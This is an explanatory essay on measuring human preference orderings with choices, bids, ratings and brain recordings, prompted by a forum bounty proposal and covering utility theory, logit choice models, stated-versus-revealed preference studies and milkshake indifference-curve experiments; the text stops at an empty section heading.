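# Measuring human preference orderings with neuroscience and predicting choices on new stimuli

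## What the proposal asks for, and the concepts it rests on

Preference measurement means finding out how a person ranks a set of options, in enough detail for someone else to predict what that person will choose. Economists mostly infer the ranking from choices, and survey researchers ask for it. Neuroscientists also record brain activity while people look at, rate or choose between things like snacks and faces, and have used brain scans to predict which snack a person will pick. Brain recordings might also explain where the ranking came from, which a list of choices cannot do. In November 2021, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, suggested a prize for doing both at once.

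### The forum comment

The comment answers Emerson Spartz's (2021) post *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty for coming up with a good bounty*, which asked readers for tasks that a funder might offer a reward for. Spartz thought that effective altruists used bounties too little. He called the post a quick experiment, set a deadline of 15 November, and promised $1,000 to anyone whose idea found a funder. The ideas had to relate to existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or irreversible collapse.

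About five and a half hours later, NicholasKross posted "Exploring Human Value Codification". It proposed a prize for a paper or study with a "mathematical (or otherwise engineering-ready) framework to measure human's real preference-ordering directly". Kross described this as basically a neuroscience experiment or a proposal for one. With such a framework, someone could make new, closely similar stimuli and "reliably predict which ones human subjects will prefer more". They would also understand, in neuroscientific terms, how the ordering came about. Kross limited the stimuli to gradients of pleasure so that the experiment would harm nobody. The prize would be $5,000 to $10,000 for a proposal, and more for a real experiment.

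Kross's comment is a few sentences long and doesn't specify an experimental design, brain region, recording method or threshold for "reliably", so it isn't a research programme. Nobody replied to it in the thread. Spartz guessed that at least one of the submitted ideas had an 80% chance of being funded by February 2022, and in March 2023 he reported that he and his colleagues had built a bounty platform and paid out a few dozen bounties. The platform, Superlinear, offered prizes of the size Kross had in mind. *The $100,000 Truman Prize* (Drew Spartz, 2022) announced awards of $5,000 to $10,000 each for effective altruists who give up public credit for their work. But no funded version of Kross's idea seems to have appeared in public.

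Kross does not explain how measuring preferences relates to existential risk, the subject of the thread. The likely link is AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Alignment researchers commonly define these values as preferences, though *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes that definition. Someone who accepts the definition and worries about machines with the wrong values would want preferences measured well.

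Short as it is, the comment contains four separable requirements, and an experiment can meet some of them while missing the others:

1. A measurement precise enough to build on. "Engineering-ready" suggests numbers with known errors, which another laboratory could reproduce and use. A picture of a brain region that responds to nice things would not be enough. The phrase "real preference" is ambiguous, since what people say, what they do and what they would endorse on reflection can differ.
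2. New stimuli that look alike. This rules out easy successes. Anyone can predict that most people will take chocolate over raw liver, and no brain scanner is necessary.
3. Reliable prediction of which stimulus a person will prefer, made before the person chooses.
4. A neural explanation of the ranking. A model could predict every choice correctly and still leave this one untouched.

Measuring preferences "directly" is harder than it looks, because the obvious way to check whether a brain signal reflects a person's preference is to compare it with what the person chooses or says. The measurement then depends on choices or statements.

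### Orderings and utility numbers

A preference ordering is one person's ranking of options from better to worse. It must be complete, meaning that for any two options A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, or both, in which case they are indifferent. It must also be transitive, meaning that if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they find A at least as good as C.

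A woman choosing among three snacks prefers chocolate to an apple, an apple to crisps, and chocolate to crisps. Her preferences are complete because she can compare every pair, and transitive because they do not run in a circle. Counting how many of the three snacks each one is at least as good as, itself included, gives chocolate 3, the apple 2 and the crisps 1. In every pair, she prefers the snack with the higher number. Economists call such a number a utility.

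More generally, *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) states that on a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences are complete and transitive. The counting relies on transitivity, which ensures that chocolate beats anything the apple beats. If the woman instead preferred crisps to chocolate but kept her other two answers, chocolate would need a higher number than the apple, the apple a higher number than crisps, and crisps a higher number than chocolate, which is impossible.

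Only the order of 3, 2 and 1 matters here. The numbers 100, 2 and 1, or 3, 2.9 and −40, would describe the same three preferences equally well. These utilities are ordinal, meaning that any transformation that keeps the order is allowed. The equal gaps between 3, 2 and 1 therefore don't imply that the step from crisps to apple matters to her as much as the step from apple to chocolate.

A cardinal utility gives the steps a meaning, but it needs richer data. The standard method, which Frank Ramsey began and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined, uses lotteries. An experimenter sets the utility of crisps at 0 and chocolate at 1, then offers the woman a choice between an apple for certain and a gamble that gives chocolate with probability p and crisps otherwise. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, the apple's utility is 0.7. The result is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius. Its zero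 and unit are arbitrary, but the sizes of differences on it can be compared.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, economists once explained choice by quantities of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could measure these quantities accurately, social scientists should rely on order alone. Kross is in effect asking whether neuroscience can now measure them accurately. But the comment treats pleasure and preference as interchangeable, when people also prefer things for reasons other than pleasure.

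Actual people may not satisfy either condition. Completeness can fail when a person has no common basis for comparing two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Transitivity can fail when a different feature decides each comparison. For example, someone comparing three boxes, each with a red, a green and a blue ball, might prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, each time noticing no difference in the other two colours.

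Philosophers and economists often reply that circular preferences are irrational, and their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose the woman whose preferences run in a circle starts with chocolate. She pays 10 cents to swap it for crisps, another 10 to swap the crisps for an apple, and another 10 to swap the apple for the chocolate. She now has what she started with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will pay for each swap regardless of the earlier ones, but a person who notices the pattern may well refuse. A remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson seems more relevant to measurement. He asked what it could mean to use a number for length if "longer than" were not transitive, and thought the same question applied to "preferred to". If a laboratory finds that someone's choices run in a circle, it can still record them, but it has no single number per option to look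 for in the brain.

When options look alike, a person's indifference between them may not be transitive. Consider a row of 1,000 cups of coffee in which the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. A drinker cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. One fix is to say that a person prefers A to B only when A's utility exceeds B's by more than some threshold, called the just noticeable difference. The stimuli for Kross's test have to look similar but differ enough for the person to care which one they get.

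### Choices that vary

People don't always make the same choice when offered the same options. Offered chocolate or an apple ten times, someone may choose chocolate seven times, whereas an ordering, taken literally, implies that the woman will choose it every time. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that the value of an option fluctuates from moment to moment, and economists have since developed the idea under the name of random utility. In this model, each option has a stable value v, to which a random error, positive or negative, is added at the moment of choice, and the person picks the option with the higher total.

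To get from there to a formula, one has to assume something about the errors. The person chooses A over B when the error on B minus the error on A is smaller than vA − vB. If the two errors are independent and follow the same extreme value distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), their difference follows a logistic distribution, as lecture notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, derive. With the scale of the errors set to 1, the probability of choosing A is

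P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(vA − vB)))

This is the logit choice rule. If chocolate has a value of 2, the apple 1 and the crisps 0, the difference between chocolate and the apple is 1. The probability of choosing chocolate is then 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so she should choose it about 73 times out of 100. The difference between chocolate and the crisps is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. When two snacks have equal value, the probability of choosing either one is 0.5.

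Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the same rule from quite different premises, the axioms of the psychologist Duncan Luce. The central axiom is that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available. Daniel McFadden developed the version for several options in the 1970s. The Nobel Prize organisation's page on *Daniel L. McFadden* says his work helped to predict how many people would use public transport.

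The values in the logit rule are no longer merely ordinal. Adding 5 to the values of all three snacks changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula, but raising chocolate from 2 to 100 would turn a 73% preference into a near certainty. Choice frequencies can therefore supply a kind of cardinal scale without lotteries. The scale measures how consistently a person chooses, relative to the noise in their choices. Treating it as a measure of how strongly they care requires a further assumption, since a person might always choose the blue pen over the black one but hardly mind getting the black one.

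The rule also limits how accurately choices can be predicted. If two look-alike stimuli differ in value by 0.2, the person chooses the better one about 55% of the time, so even somebody who knew both values perfectly could not predict the choice more accurately than that. Stimuli that look alike can differ a good deal in value, as two similar faces can in appeal, but often their values will be close, and requiring similar stimuli then makes reliable prediction harder. A fairer standard for such pairs is whether the predicted probabilities are right, meaning that people choose about 73% of the options given a 73% chance.

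### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygenated blood than the neurons use. Haemoglobin that has lost its oxygen slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the signal rises as fresh blood replaces it. The rise is small and peaks around five seconds after the event that caused it. A typical scan covers the whole brain every second or two, in cubes two or three millimetres wide that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. This makes fMRI the main tool for finding where activity increases with value in a healthy person's brain, including deep regions, but its slow signal makes it poor at following a decision that takes half a second. The signal also weakens near the air-filled sinuses, which lie close to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex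 (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes where researchers often look for activity related to value.

Electroencephalography (EEG) has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt, which arise when very many neurons with the same orientation receive input together. EEG can time this activity to about a millisecond, but it locates the sources poorly because the skull blurs the voltages and many different arrangements of sources inside the head could produce the same pattern on the scalp. Deep structures contribute little to the signal. The response to one picture is usually smaller than the background activity, so experimenters tend to average over dozens of presentations. This is awkward if the aim is to measure someone's reaction to a stimulus they have never seen before.

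Single-neuron recording is the most direct way to measure the activity of neurons. A fine electrode placed next to a neuron detects its action potentials, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, and the experimenter counts how many occur per second. Most of this work is done in monkeys and rodents. In humans, it is almost always limited to patients who have had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures, so the regions that can be recorded depend on the patient's illness.

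A firing rate has a natural unit, so if it encoded value, it could supply the cardinal scale that Pareto lacked. Many neurons do change their activity with subjective value, the number that best accounts for an individual's choices in a given task. But Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that this does not show that the brain encodes value, either in that region (just above the eyes) or anywhere else. If a neuron fires more for chocolate than for an apple, its activity could reflect how much attention the chocolate attracts or how ready the person is to reach for it, both of which tend to increase with value. A signal that only accompanies value can still predict choices, so the objection is mainly a problem for the neural explanation, which has to show what the activity does in producing the choice.

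Whichever instrument supplies the data, the test of a predictor is out-of-sample prediction, which means predicting choices for items or people that were not used to fit the model. An fMRI scan yields tens of thousands of measurements per snack. With only forty snacks, some set of model weights will almost always reproduce a person's forty ratings exactly, even if somebody shuffled the ratings first, so an exact fit is no evidence that the model can predict preferences. Researchers can instead fit the model on thirty snacks, say, and have it predict choices between pairs of the other ten, where random guessing would get half of the pairs right.

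The difficulty of this test depends on what the experimenter holds back. Predicting a repeat of a choice the model has already seen is easy, and predicting the same person's choice about a new snack is harder. Predicting a new person's choices is a different problem, since people disagree. Kross's version requires items that did not exist when the model was fitted and that resemble each other. A model that has only learned that somebody likes chocolate could do quite well on ten unseen snacks from a supermarket shelf, but it would have no basis for predicting a choice between two recipes for the same chocolate bar.

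## Deciding which preferences to measure

Before testing a predictor on ten unseen snacks, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Kross asked for people's "real" preference ordering, which could mean at least four things: what people say they prefer, what they choose when the choice has consequences, what they enjoy, or what they would endorse on reflection. The four nearly always match when the options are chocolate and raw liver. For other options, they differ often enough that two laboratories measuring different ones could both be accurate and still disagree about what the same person prefers.

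### One smoker, four answers

A smoker on a fifteen-minute break can have a cigarette, a piece of nicotine gum, a coffee or a walk. He wrote on a form at his doctor's surgery that he would go for a walk. When the break comes, an open packet of cigarettes is on the table, and he smokes. If he rated his pleasure every minute over many such breaks, coffee would score highest, because by now the cigarette does little more than relieve a craving. If he knew the facts and thought it over, he would choose the gum, because he wants to quit and has avoided it only because he wrongly believes it is as dangerous as smoking.

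| Target | His first choice | What would show that the measurement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What he says | Walk | He answers the same question differently |
| What he chooses | Cigarette | He takes something else when the break comes |
| What he enjoys | Coffee | His minute-by-minute ratings favour something else |
| What he would endorse | Gum | He still wants something else once he knows the facts and has thought it over |

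The smoker is invented, but his conflict is common. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey from 2000 in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed to quit in the previous year, stopping for at least a day. A scan of the smoker's brain during his break might contain signals related to all four answers, but the experimenter could not use it to determine which answer is his "real" preference.

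### What people say and what they do

Economists usually measure hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and actual choices, in money. They compare what people say they would pay for a product with what people bid when they have to pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 115 such comparisons from 77 studies. On average, people said they would pay 21% more than they really would. In 16 comparisons, they said they would pay less than they really would.

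Earlier meta-analyses concentrated on public goods, such as clean air, and their estimates are higher and less consistent. One found a median ratio of stated to actual value of 1.35 across 28 studies, while another found that people overstated value by a factor of about 3 on average across 29 studies. These results probably differ partly because a few very large ratios can raise an average a lot while barely changing a median. *Altruism costs*, a brain-imaging study of donations, also reports that the bias tends to be greater for public goods, which have no market price to guide people's answers.

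For a preference ordering, the size of the bias matters less than whether it is the same for every option. If someone inflated all their values by 21%, their ranking would not change. But Schmidt and Bijmolt's fitted model predicts an overstatement of 9% for convenience goods and 28% for specialty goods, the kind people go to some trouble to find. With those biases, a man who would really pay $10 for a convenience good and $9 for a specialty good would say $10.90 and $11.52, which reverses their order. Inferring values from a series of hypothetical choices between products, as marketing textbooks recommend, raised the ratio of stated to real value by 11% compared with asking for a price.

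The bias can change direction. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, asked 27 people in a scanner to bid up to $4 for the right not to eat foods such as pigs' feet or a large dollop of wasabi. In the first block, the participants only imagined the consequences. In the second, they knew that the computer would pick one trial and draw a price at random, and that anyone who had bid less than the price would have to eat two or three spoonfuls. They bid more to avoid the foods when the choice was real. Kang and Camerer propose that people who only imagine a choice underestimate both how much they will mind paying and how disgusted they will be, but underestimate the disgust more with foods like these. They call this a hot-cold empathy gap, meaning that someone in a calm state misjudges what they will want in an aroused one. In an earlier study they cite, smokers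 who had no craving similarly underestimated how much they would value a cigarette when they craved one.

Kang, Rangel and colleagues (2011), in *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas*, scanned people making real and hypothetical purchases of consumer goods. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum tracked the value of the goods in both cases, but more strongly when the purchase was real. Because the same regions are involved, researchers may be able to find a value signal without making every choice real. But a model fitted to hypothetical trials would have the wrong scale for real ones. The hypothetical block always came first in both of these experiments, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the difference.

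The gap between real and hypothetical choices does not always appear. *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions* (2009) compared real and hypothetical sums of money that people would receive or lose after a delay, and found no difference in how steeply people discounted the two. Hypothetical money may be easier to value because people know what ten dollars is worth without having to imagine a taste or a smell.

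Food is harder, as *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment* (Medic, Ziauddeen and colleagues, 2016) found in a study of 23 lean and 40 overweight people. The participants rated 50 snacks for health and taste. In the scanner, they said how willing they would be to swap a reference food for each snack, knowing that no swap would take place. Activity in the vmPFC rose with their willingness, and the researchers estimated how much each person's health ratings contributed to that activity. Two and a half hours after the scanning session began, the participants ate what they liked from a buffet lunch, and the researchers weighed the leftovers.

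Health counted about as much in the overweight participants' hypothetical choices and vmPFC activity as in the lean participants'. In both groups, people whose vmPFC activity depended more on health later ate a larger share of healthy food at the buffet. But at the same level of this neural measure, overweight participants ate a smaller share of healthy food than lean ones. The hypothetical task therefore measured real differences between individuals but not the difference between the groups. However, people at the buffet were also hungrier than in the scanner, had no time limit and could take several things, so the experiment can't show that real consequences alone produced the gap.

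Researchers have tried to make answers to hypothetical questions more accurate by asking people how certain they are, urging them to answer as if the choice were real, or having them swear an oath. Others correct the answers afterwards with a statistical formula. According to *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim and colleagues, 2013), the limits of these methods are so widely acknowledged that economists mostly reserve them for cases where they have no related choices to study, such as valuing an unspoilt coastline.

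### When choice is the standard

Economists have mostly inferred preferences from choices rather than statements since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand from purchases alone, without assuming that utility is a quantity in the mind. His main condition was that someone who buys A when they could have afforded B should not, on another occasion, buy B when they could have afforded A. If a person's purchases meet a somewhat stronger version of this consistency condition, an economist can construct a preference ordering that reproduces them. The ordering summarises what the person chooses, and the economist doesn't need to know why they choose it.

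Amartya Sen thought that inferring preferences from choices alone left out too much. One of his examples is a person who takes an apple from a bowl of two but politely leaves the last one. Her choices look inconsistent, although she likes apples just as much in both cases. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen also described commitment, which is knowingly choosing something worse for oneself because one thinks it is right. An ordering built from choices mixes such principles with tastes, so a brain signal for taste would differ from it even if both were measured accurately.

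Daniel Hausman objects that a choice reflects what the person believes about the options as well as how they rank them. The smoker who avoids gum because he thinks it is dangerous has not revealed that he prefers a cigarette to harmless gum, because he does not know that harmless gum is on offer. Hausman takes a preference to be an overall comparative evaluation, which causes a choice only in combination with beliefs. This matters a good deal for Kross's test, which requires new stimuli. Someone choosing between photographs of two chocolate bars they have never tasted is partly guessing how the bars taste, and a wrong guess will look exactly like a preference. The problem nearly disappears with pictures of faces, because looking at the picture is the whole experience.

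Beshears and colleagues accept that choices are informative, but list five circumstances in which choices become a poor guide to a person's true interests, which the researchers call normative preferences: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Their evidence on passive choice comes from four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave.

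In lecture slides on the same subject, Laibson (2010) reports that after one year at a typical firm, 40% of employees join if they have to enrol themselves, 50% if they only have to tick a box, 70% if the firm makes them decide, and 90% if it enrols them by default. All of these are revealed preferences, and he asks which is the normative one. Laboratory experiments also have small defaults, such as where the cursor starts on a rating scale. Kang and Camerer randomised this starting point, as did Medic and colleagues.

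Timing can produce two orderings in one person even when nothing about the options changes. In a standard model of present bias, a person gives full weight to what happens now and multiplies everything later by a fraction β, here one half. (The model has a second discount factor, δ, which Beshears and colleagues set to 1 in their example.) Their example concerns an investment, but the numbers fit the smoker. Suppose that skipping a cigarette costs him 4 units of discomfort at the time and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. If he plans the day before, both lie in the future and he halves both:

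−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

He therefore plans to skip it. When the break arrives, the discomfort counts in full:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

Now he smokes. An experimenter who let him commit on Monday to Tuesday's choice would record the opposite preference from one who waited until Tuesday, even though both choices would have real consequences.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) proposes a way to keep choice as the standard despite such conflicts. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the default, timing or wording. The smoker's conflicting choices then leave smoking and abstaining unranked. This avoids having to decide which choice reflects his true preference, but gives up completeness, one of the two properties an ordering needs. Taken literally, the rule also handles ordinary noise badly,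 since it doesn't rank chocolate above the apple for someone who picks chocolate seven times out of ten. The paper does allow an analyst to discard some choices, for instance when neuroscience or other evidence besides the choices themselves shows that the person misperceived the options, which gives brain data a modest but fairly well-defined role.

### Enjoying something and wanting it

Kross wrote of gradients of pleasure, which suggests that the quantity to measure might be enjoyment. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. They proposed measuring experienced utility by recording how good or bad each moment feels and adding up the results.

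People's choices and their experiences can diverge even in a simple decision. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. Asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 more seconds of discomfort. They seem to have judged each trial by its worst moment and its end, and ignored how long it lasted. A model that predicts they will prefer the longer trial is correct if the target is choice, but wrong if the target is experience.

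The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a related split in the brain between liking a reward and wanting it. He and his colleagues removed almost all the dopamine from parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved even with food available. Yet when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they made the same tongue movements as healthy rats, which Berridge reads as signs of pleasure. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for something sweet without appearing to enjoy it more. By "wanting", Berridge means a pull towards a reward. The sight or smell of the reward can trigger this pull, which need not match any conscious plan or judgement. Medic and colleagues suggest this as one reason the overweight participants' choices shifted when real food appeared.

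*Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice* (Bushong, King and colleagues, 2013) found that people would pay 40% to 61% more for an item when it was in front of them than when they saw a picture or a written description. They probably wouldn't have enjoyed the item 40% more. This difference between wanting and liking makes activity in the ventral striatum hard to interpret, because the region contributes to both. A signal there could predict that a smoker will reach for a cigarette but be a poor predictor of how much he will enjoy it.

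Enjoyment also depends on more than the product. Beshears and colleagues point out that a person who prefers the taste of Pepsi in a blind test may still buy Coke, and that this may not be a mistake if drinking from a Coke bottle makes them feel good. An experimenter who shows the brand therefore measures enjoyment of something closer to what the person actually buys, rather than of the liquid alone.

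### What people would endorse on reflection

The preferences people would hold on reflection are the most attractive candidate for their "real" preferences, but the hardest to observe. Beshears and colleagues describe six indirect ways to identify normative preferences, several of which would work in a laboratory. An experimenter can remove the default and force a decision, or give more weight to the choices of people who are experienced or know the subject. New credit card holders, for instance, pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, probably not because they prefer to. Averaging over many people cancels random errors, but it also removes the individual differences that Kross wanted to measure.

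An experimenter can also model the mistakes and subtract them. If they estimate the smoker's β at one half and regard present bias as an error, they can set β to 1 and recompute. Skipping the cigarette is then worth −4 + 6 = +2, so under this correction he prefers to skip it. But neither his choices nor a scan shows that present bias is an error. The experimenter added that as a moral assumption, and somebody who thinks that present pleasure deserves its extra weight would infer the opposite ordering from the same data.

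Asking people to reflect is easier, and Beshears and colleagues argue that economists have been too quick to dismiss such self-reports. A researcher can ask a diner what she wants four hours before dinner, when there is no choice to observe. But people may not act on what they say they want. At one company, two thirds of survey respondents said that they saved too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did. Brief instruction does not reliably help either. Researchers used a two-page survey to explain to employees that they were forgoing free money from their employer, and the employees still did not enrol. Having someone read a leaflet about sugar for five minutes would therefore be weak evidence that their choice between two desserts shows an informed preference.

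### Whether brain data can bear on preference at all

Some economists think the whole project rests on a confusion. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that in economics, "a person prefers A to B" means only that the person would choose A when both are available. In their view, economic models describe choices and not brain activity, so a brain scan can neither support nor refute them. Two models that predict the same choices in every situation are the same model for economic purposes, even if only one of them resembles the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that psychology may inspire a new model, but they think it has to be tested against choices.

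Colin Camerer replied in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008) that even if economists only want to predict choices, they have no reason to reject variables that help predict them. They could add a measure of brain activity to a model that already includes prices and incomes if it improved the forecasts. He and others have compared this to the theory of the firm. Economists once treated the firm as a box that turned inputs into outputs, and they learned a good deal when they studied the contracts and incentives inside it.

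Bernheim took a position between them in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2009). He rejected the view that brain data are irrelevant by definition, but many of neuroeconomists' claims did not impress him. An economist who wants to know how a tax affects smoking can compare taxes with cigarette sales. The tax acts through processes in smokers' brains, but the economist can estimate its effect without knowing about them. Brain data become useful to economists if they improve predictions for situations in which nobody has yet observed choices, or help to decide which variables belong in a model.

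Bernheim and Camerer later joined Rangel and Alec Smith in testing that possibility. Smith and colleagues largely accept Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of a preference as what a person would choose. By that definition, any method that accurately forecasts the choice reveals the preference, even if it uses brain responses recorded while the person is only looking at snacks. They report often hearing the objection that such forecasts are most useful where nobody will ever see the real choice, so nobody can check them. They answer that economists extrapolate beyond their data all the time, and that confidence in a method can grow as it correctly predicts choices in related cases where they can be observed.

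Camerer and Bernheim seem to have the stronger argument about prediction, since Gul and Pesendorfer's definition doesn't restrict the evidence a forecaster may use. But their objection does add to the doubt about Kross's word "directly", because a scan can only indirectly measure something defined by choice. Kross also wanted a neural explanation, which is a question for neuroscience and remains a fair one however economists define a preference.

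### Decisions to make before the first scan

For Kross's test, a choice with real consequences is the most workable main target, because another laboratory can check it. To make the consequences real, the experimenter can tell participants that one trial, picked at random, will determine what they eat. The experimenter can also ask participants to rate their enjoyment after tasting and to say which item they would like to be choosing in a month, treating these as separate outcomes with their own predictions. Finding that a signal tracks enjoyment rather than choice would be a real result, but switching to enjoyment after the choice predictions have failed would let almost any signal count as successful.

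The wording of the task needs the same care. *Economic value in the Brain*, a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies in which people bid for goods, warns that researchers use liking scales, ratings of unpleasantness and gambles for money as if they all measured subjective value. A person can like a dessert but think it is worth little and be unwilling to make even a small effort to get it. "How much do you like this?" and "How much would you pay for this?" may therefore produce different orderings of the same desserts, and some well-known preference reversals arise this way.

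The experimenter also has to decide how long participants go without food (or, for the smoker, without a cigarette), whether they get the item at once or next week, whether they see a photograph or the item itself, and whether they have tasted it before. Any of these conditions can affect the ranking. A hungry person in front of a real cake may rank cake and fruit differently from the same person looking at a picture of it after lunch, so a model fitted in one situation can't be assumed to work in the other until someone tests it there. Measuring a few participants in both situations would show how much the ordering changes, and it would cost much less than discovering the problem after scanning forty people.

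## Eliciting an ordering and checking that it holds together

Suppose an experimenter wants to predict real choices between snacks by people who haven't eaten for four hours. The experimenter has to turn the participants' answers into a ranking, but the same person may give different rankings depending on how the question is asked. A person may also have no stable ranking, and a method that always produces one would hide this.

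### Choices, bids and ratings

The simplest method is to show two snacks at a time and ask which one the person wants. If participants receive the snack they chose on one randomly selected trial, they have no reason to choose the one they like less. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* describes an experiment that did this with every pair from a set of consumer goods. Ten items make 45 pairs, which take a few minutes to test, but forty make 780. A sorting algorithm could rank forty snacks with fewer than 200 comparisons by skipping any pair whose result follows from earlier answers. But this assumes that preferences are transitive, so the experimenter would never discover that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

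Repeating each pair also shows how far apart the options are, because the logit rule converts choice frequencies into differences in value. This works only for fairly close pairs. If someone takes chocolate over raw liver ten times out of ten, the experimenter learns that the difference is large but not how large.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction gets a number for each item from a single question. The participant receives some money, say $5, and bids the most they would pay for a snack. A computer then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the snack; if it is lower, they keep the money. *Effect of brand and advertising medium on demand for e-cigarettes* stresses that buyers pay the drawn price, not their own bid.

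Suppose a snack is worth $3 to a woman. Bidding $4 instead of $3 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $3 and $4. At $3.50, she would pay 50 cents more than the snack is worth to her. Bidding $2 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $2 and $3. At $2.50, she would miss a snack worth 50 cents more to her than it cost. Bidding above or below $3 can't leave her better off at any price, so her best bid is $3.

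However, the penalty for a careless bid is small. If every price from $0 to $5 is equally likely, a bid of b dollars brings her an average gain of

(3b − b²/2)/5

A bid of $3 earns her 90 cents on average, and a bid of $2 or $4 earns 80. Misstating her value by a third therefore loses her only 10 cents on average, or a fifth of a cent per trial if one trial in fifty counts. Lichters, Wackershauser and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset and protocols on the applicability of the BDM mechanism*, noted that researchers had seldom checked whether people bid truthfully for real consumer goods. They had 107 consumers bid for eight products, with an option to resell, and published the data so that others could test this.

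Rating scales are quicker still, and they work for things an experimenter cannot give participants. In the experiment that used paired choices for consumer goods, participants rated the pleasantness of daily activities on a slider running from a frowning face to a smiling one. Their answers had no consequences for them, so they had no incentive to be accurate. Ratings also produce many ties. Someone who gives twelve of forty snacks a 7 leaves 66 pairs unranked, and these are likely to be the close pairs that Kross's test is about.

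### Trading one milkshake for another

Most real options have several features, and choosing between them involves giving up some of one feature for more of another. An indifference curve shows these trades by connecting all the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally. These curves are common in textbooks, but experiments had mostly measured them with hypothetical goods or with tokens for money.

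Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, measured them with milkshakes. One shake was fatty and contained no added sugar, while the other was sugary and low in fat. In each trial, the 24 participants chose between two combinations of the shakes, shown as bars on a screen. After about one choice in five, pumps delivered the chosen amounts of both shakes into the participant's mouth.

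To find one point on a curve, the researchers fixed one option at, say, 8 ml of the sugary shake and none of the fatty one. The alternative contained a small fixed amount of the fatty shake, plus an amount of the sugary shake that varied over seven levels between 0 and 8 ml. Participants chose the alternative more often when it contained more of the sugary shake. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to these frequencies to estimate how much sugary shake the alternative needed for a participant to choose each option half the time. If the alternative needed 5 ml of sugary shake alongside 1 ml of fatty shake, the participant was willing to give up 3 ml of the sugary shake for 1 ml of the fatty one.

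The researchers then increased the amount of fatty shake and repeated the procedure. Each curve consisted of the starting point and four points found this way. Each participant had three curves, which started at 2, 5 and 8 ml of the sugary shake. Every participant made 504 choices in about 55 minutes, because there were 12 points to find, with seven levels for each point and six repeats of each level.

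None of the fitted curves crossed. If two did, some combination on one curve would be exactly as good as a combination on the other that contained more of both shakes, which is impossible for someone who likes both. In four participants, though, the margins of error around neighbouring curves overlapped. Most participants valued a millilitre of the fatty shake about three times as highly as a millilitre of the sugary one. In 18 of the 24, the curves bent towards the origin, so a modest mixture was as good as a larger amount of a single shake.

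A few days later, the same people lay in a brain scanner and bid for 15 of these combinations in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, 12 times each. The scanner let the researchers also look for neural responses that follow the curves. All 24 people bid more for combinations on higher curves. For 21 of them, bids for the five combinations on the same curve did not differ significantly. The bids were noisier than the choices, but the curves fitted to them had much the same shape. Choosing between two options and naming a price for one are different tasks, so this is good evidence that both methods were measuring the same thing.

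The curves also rank mixtures that a participant has never tasted, including pairs that differ by a millilitre. For milkshakes, this comes close to what Kross asked for, and it requires no brain data. But the method depends on knowing which two quantities matter and being able to dispense them by the millilitre, and nobody knows the equivalent quantities for faces. The researchers also made the experiment easier by excluding people who valued one shake more than three times as highly as the other and by always moving along the curve in the same direction, which can affect where the points fall.

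### Testing the answers for contradictions

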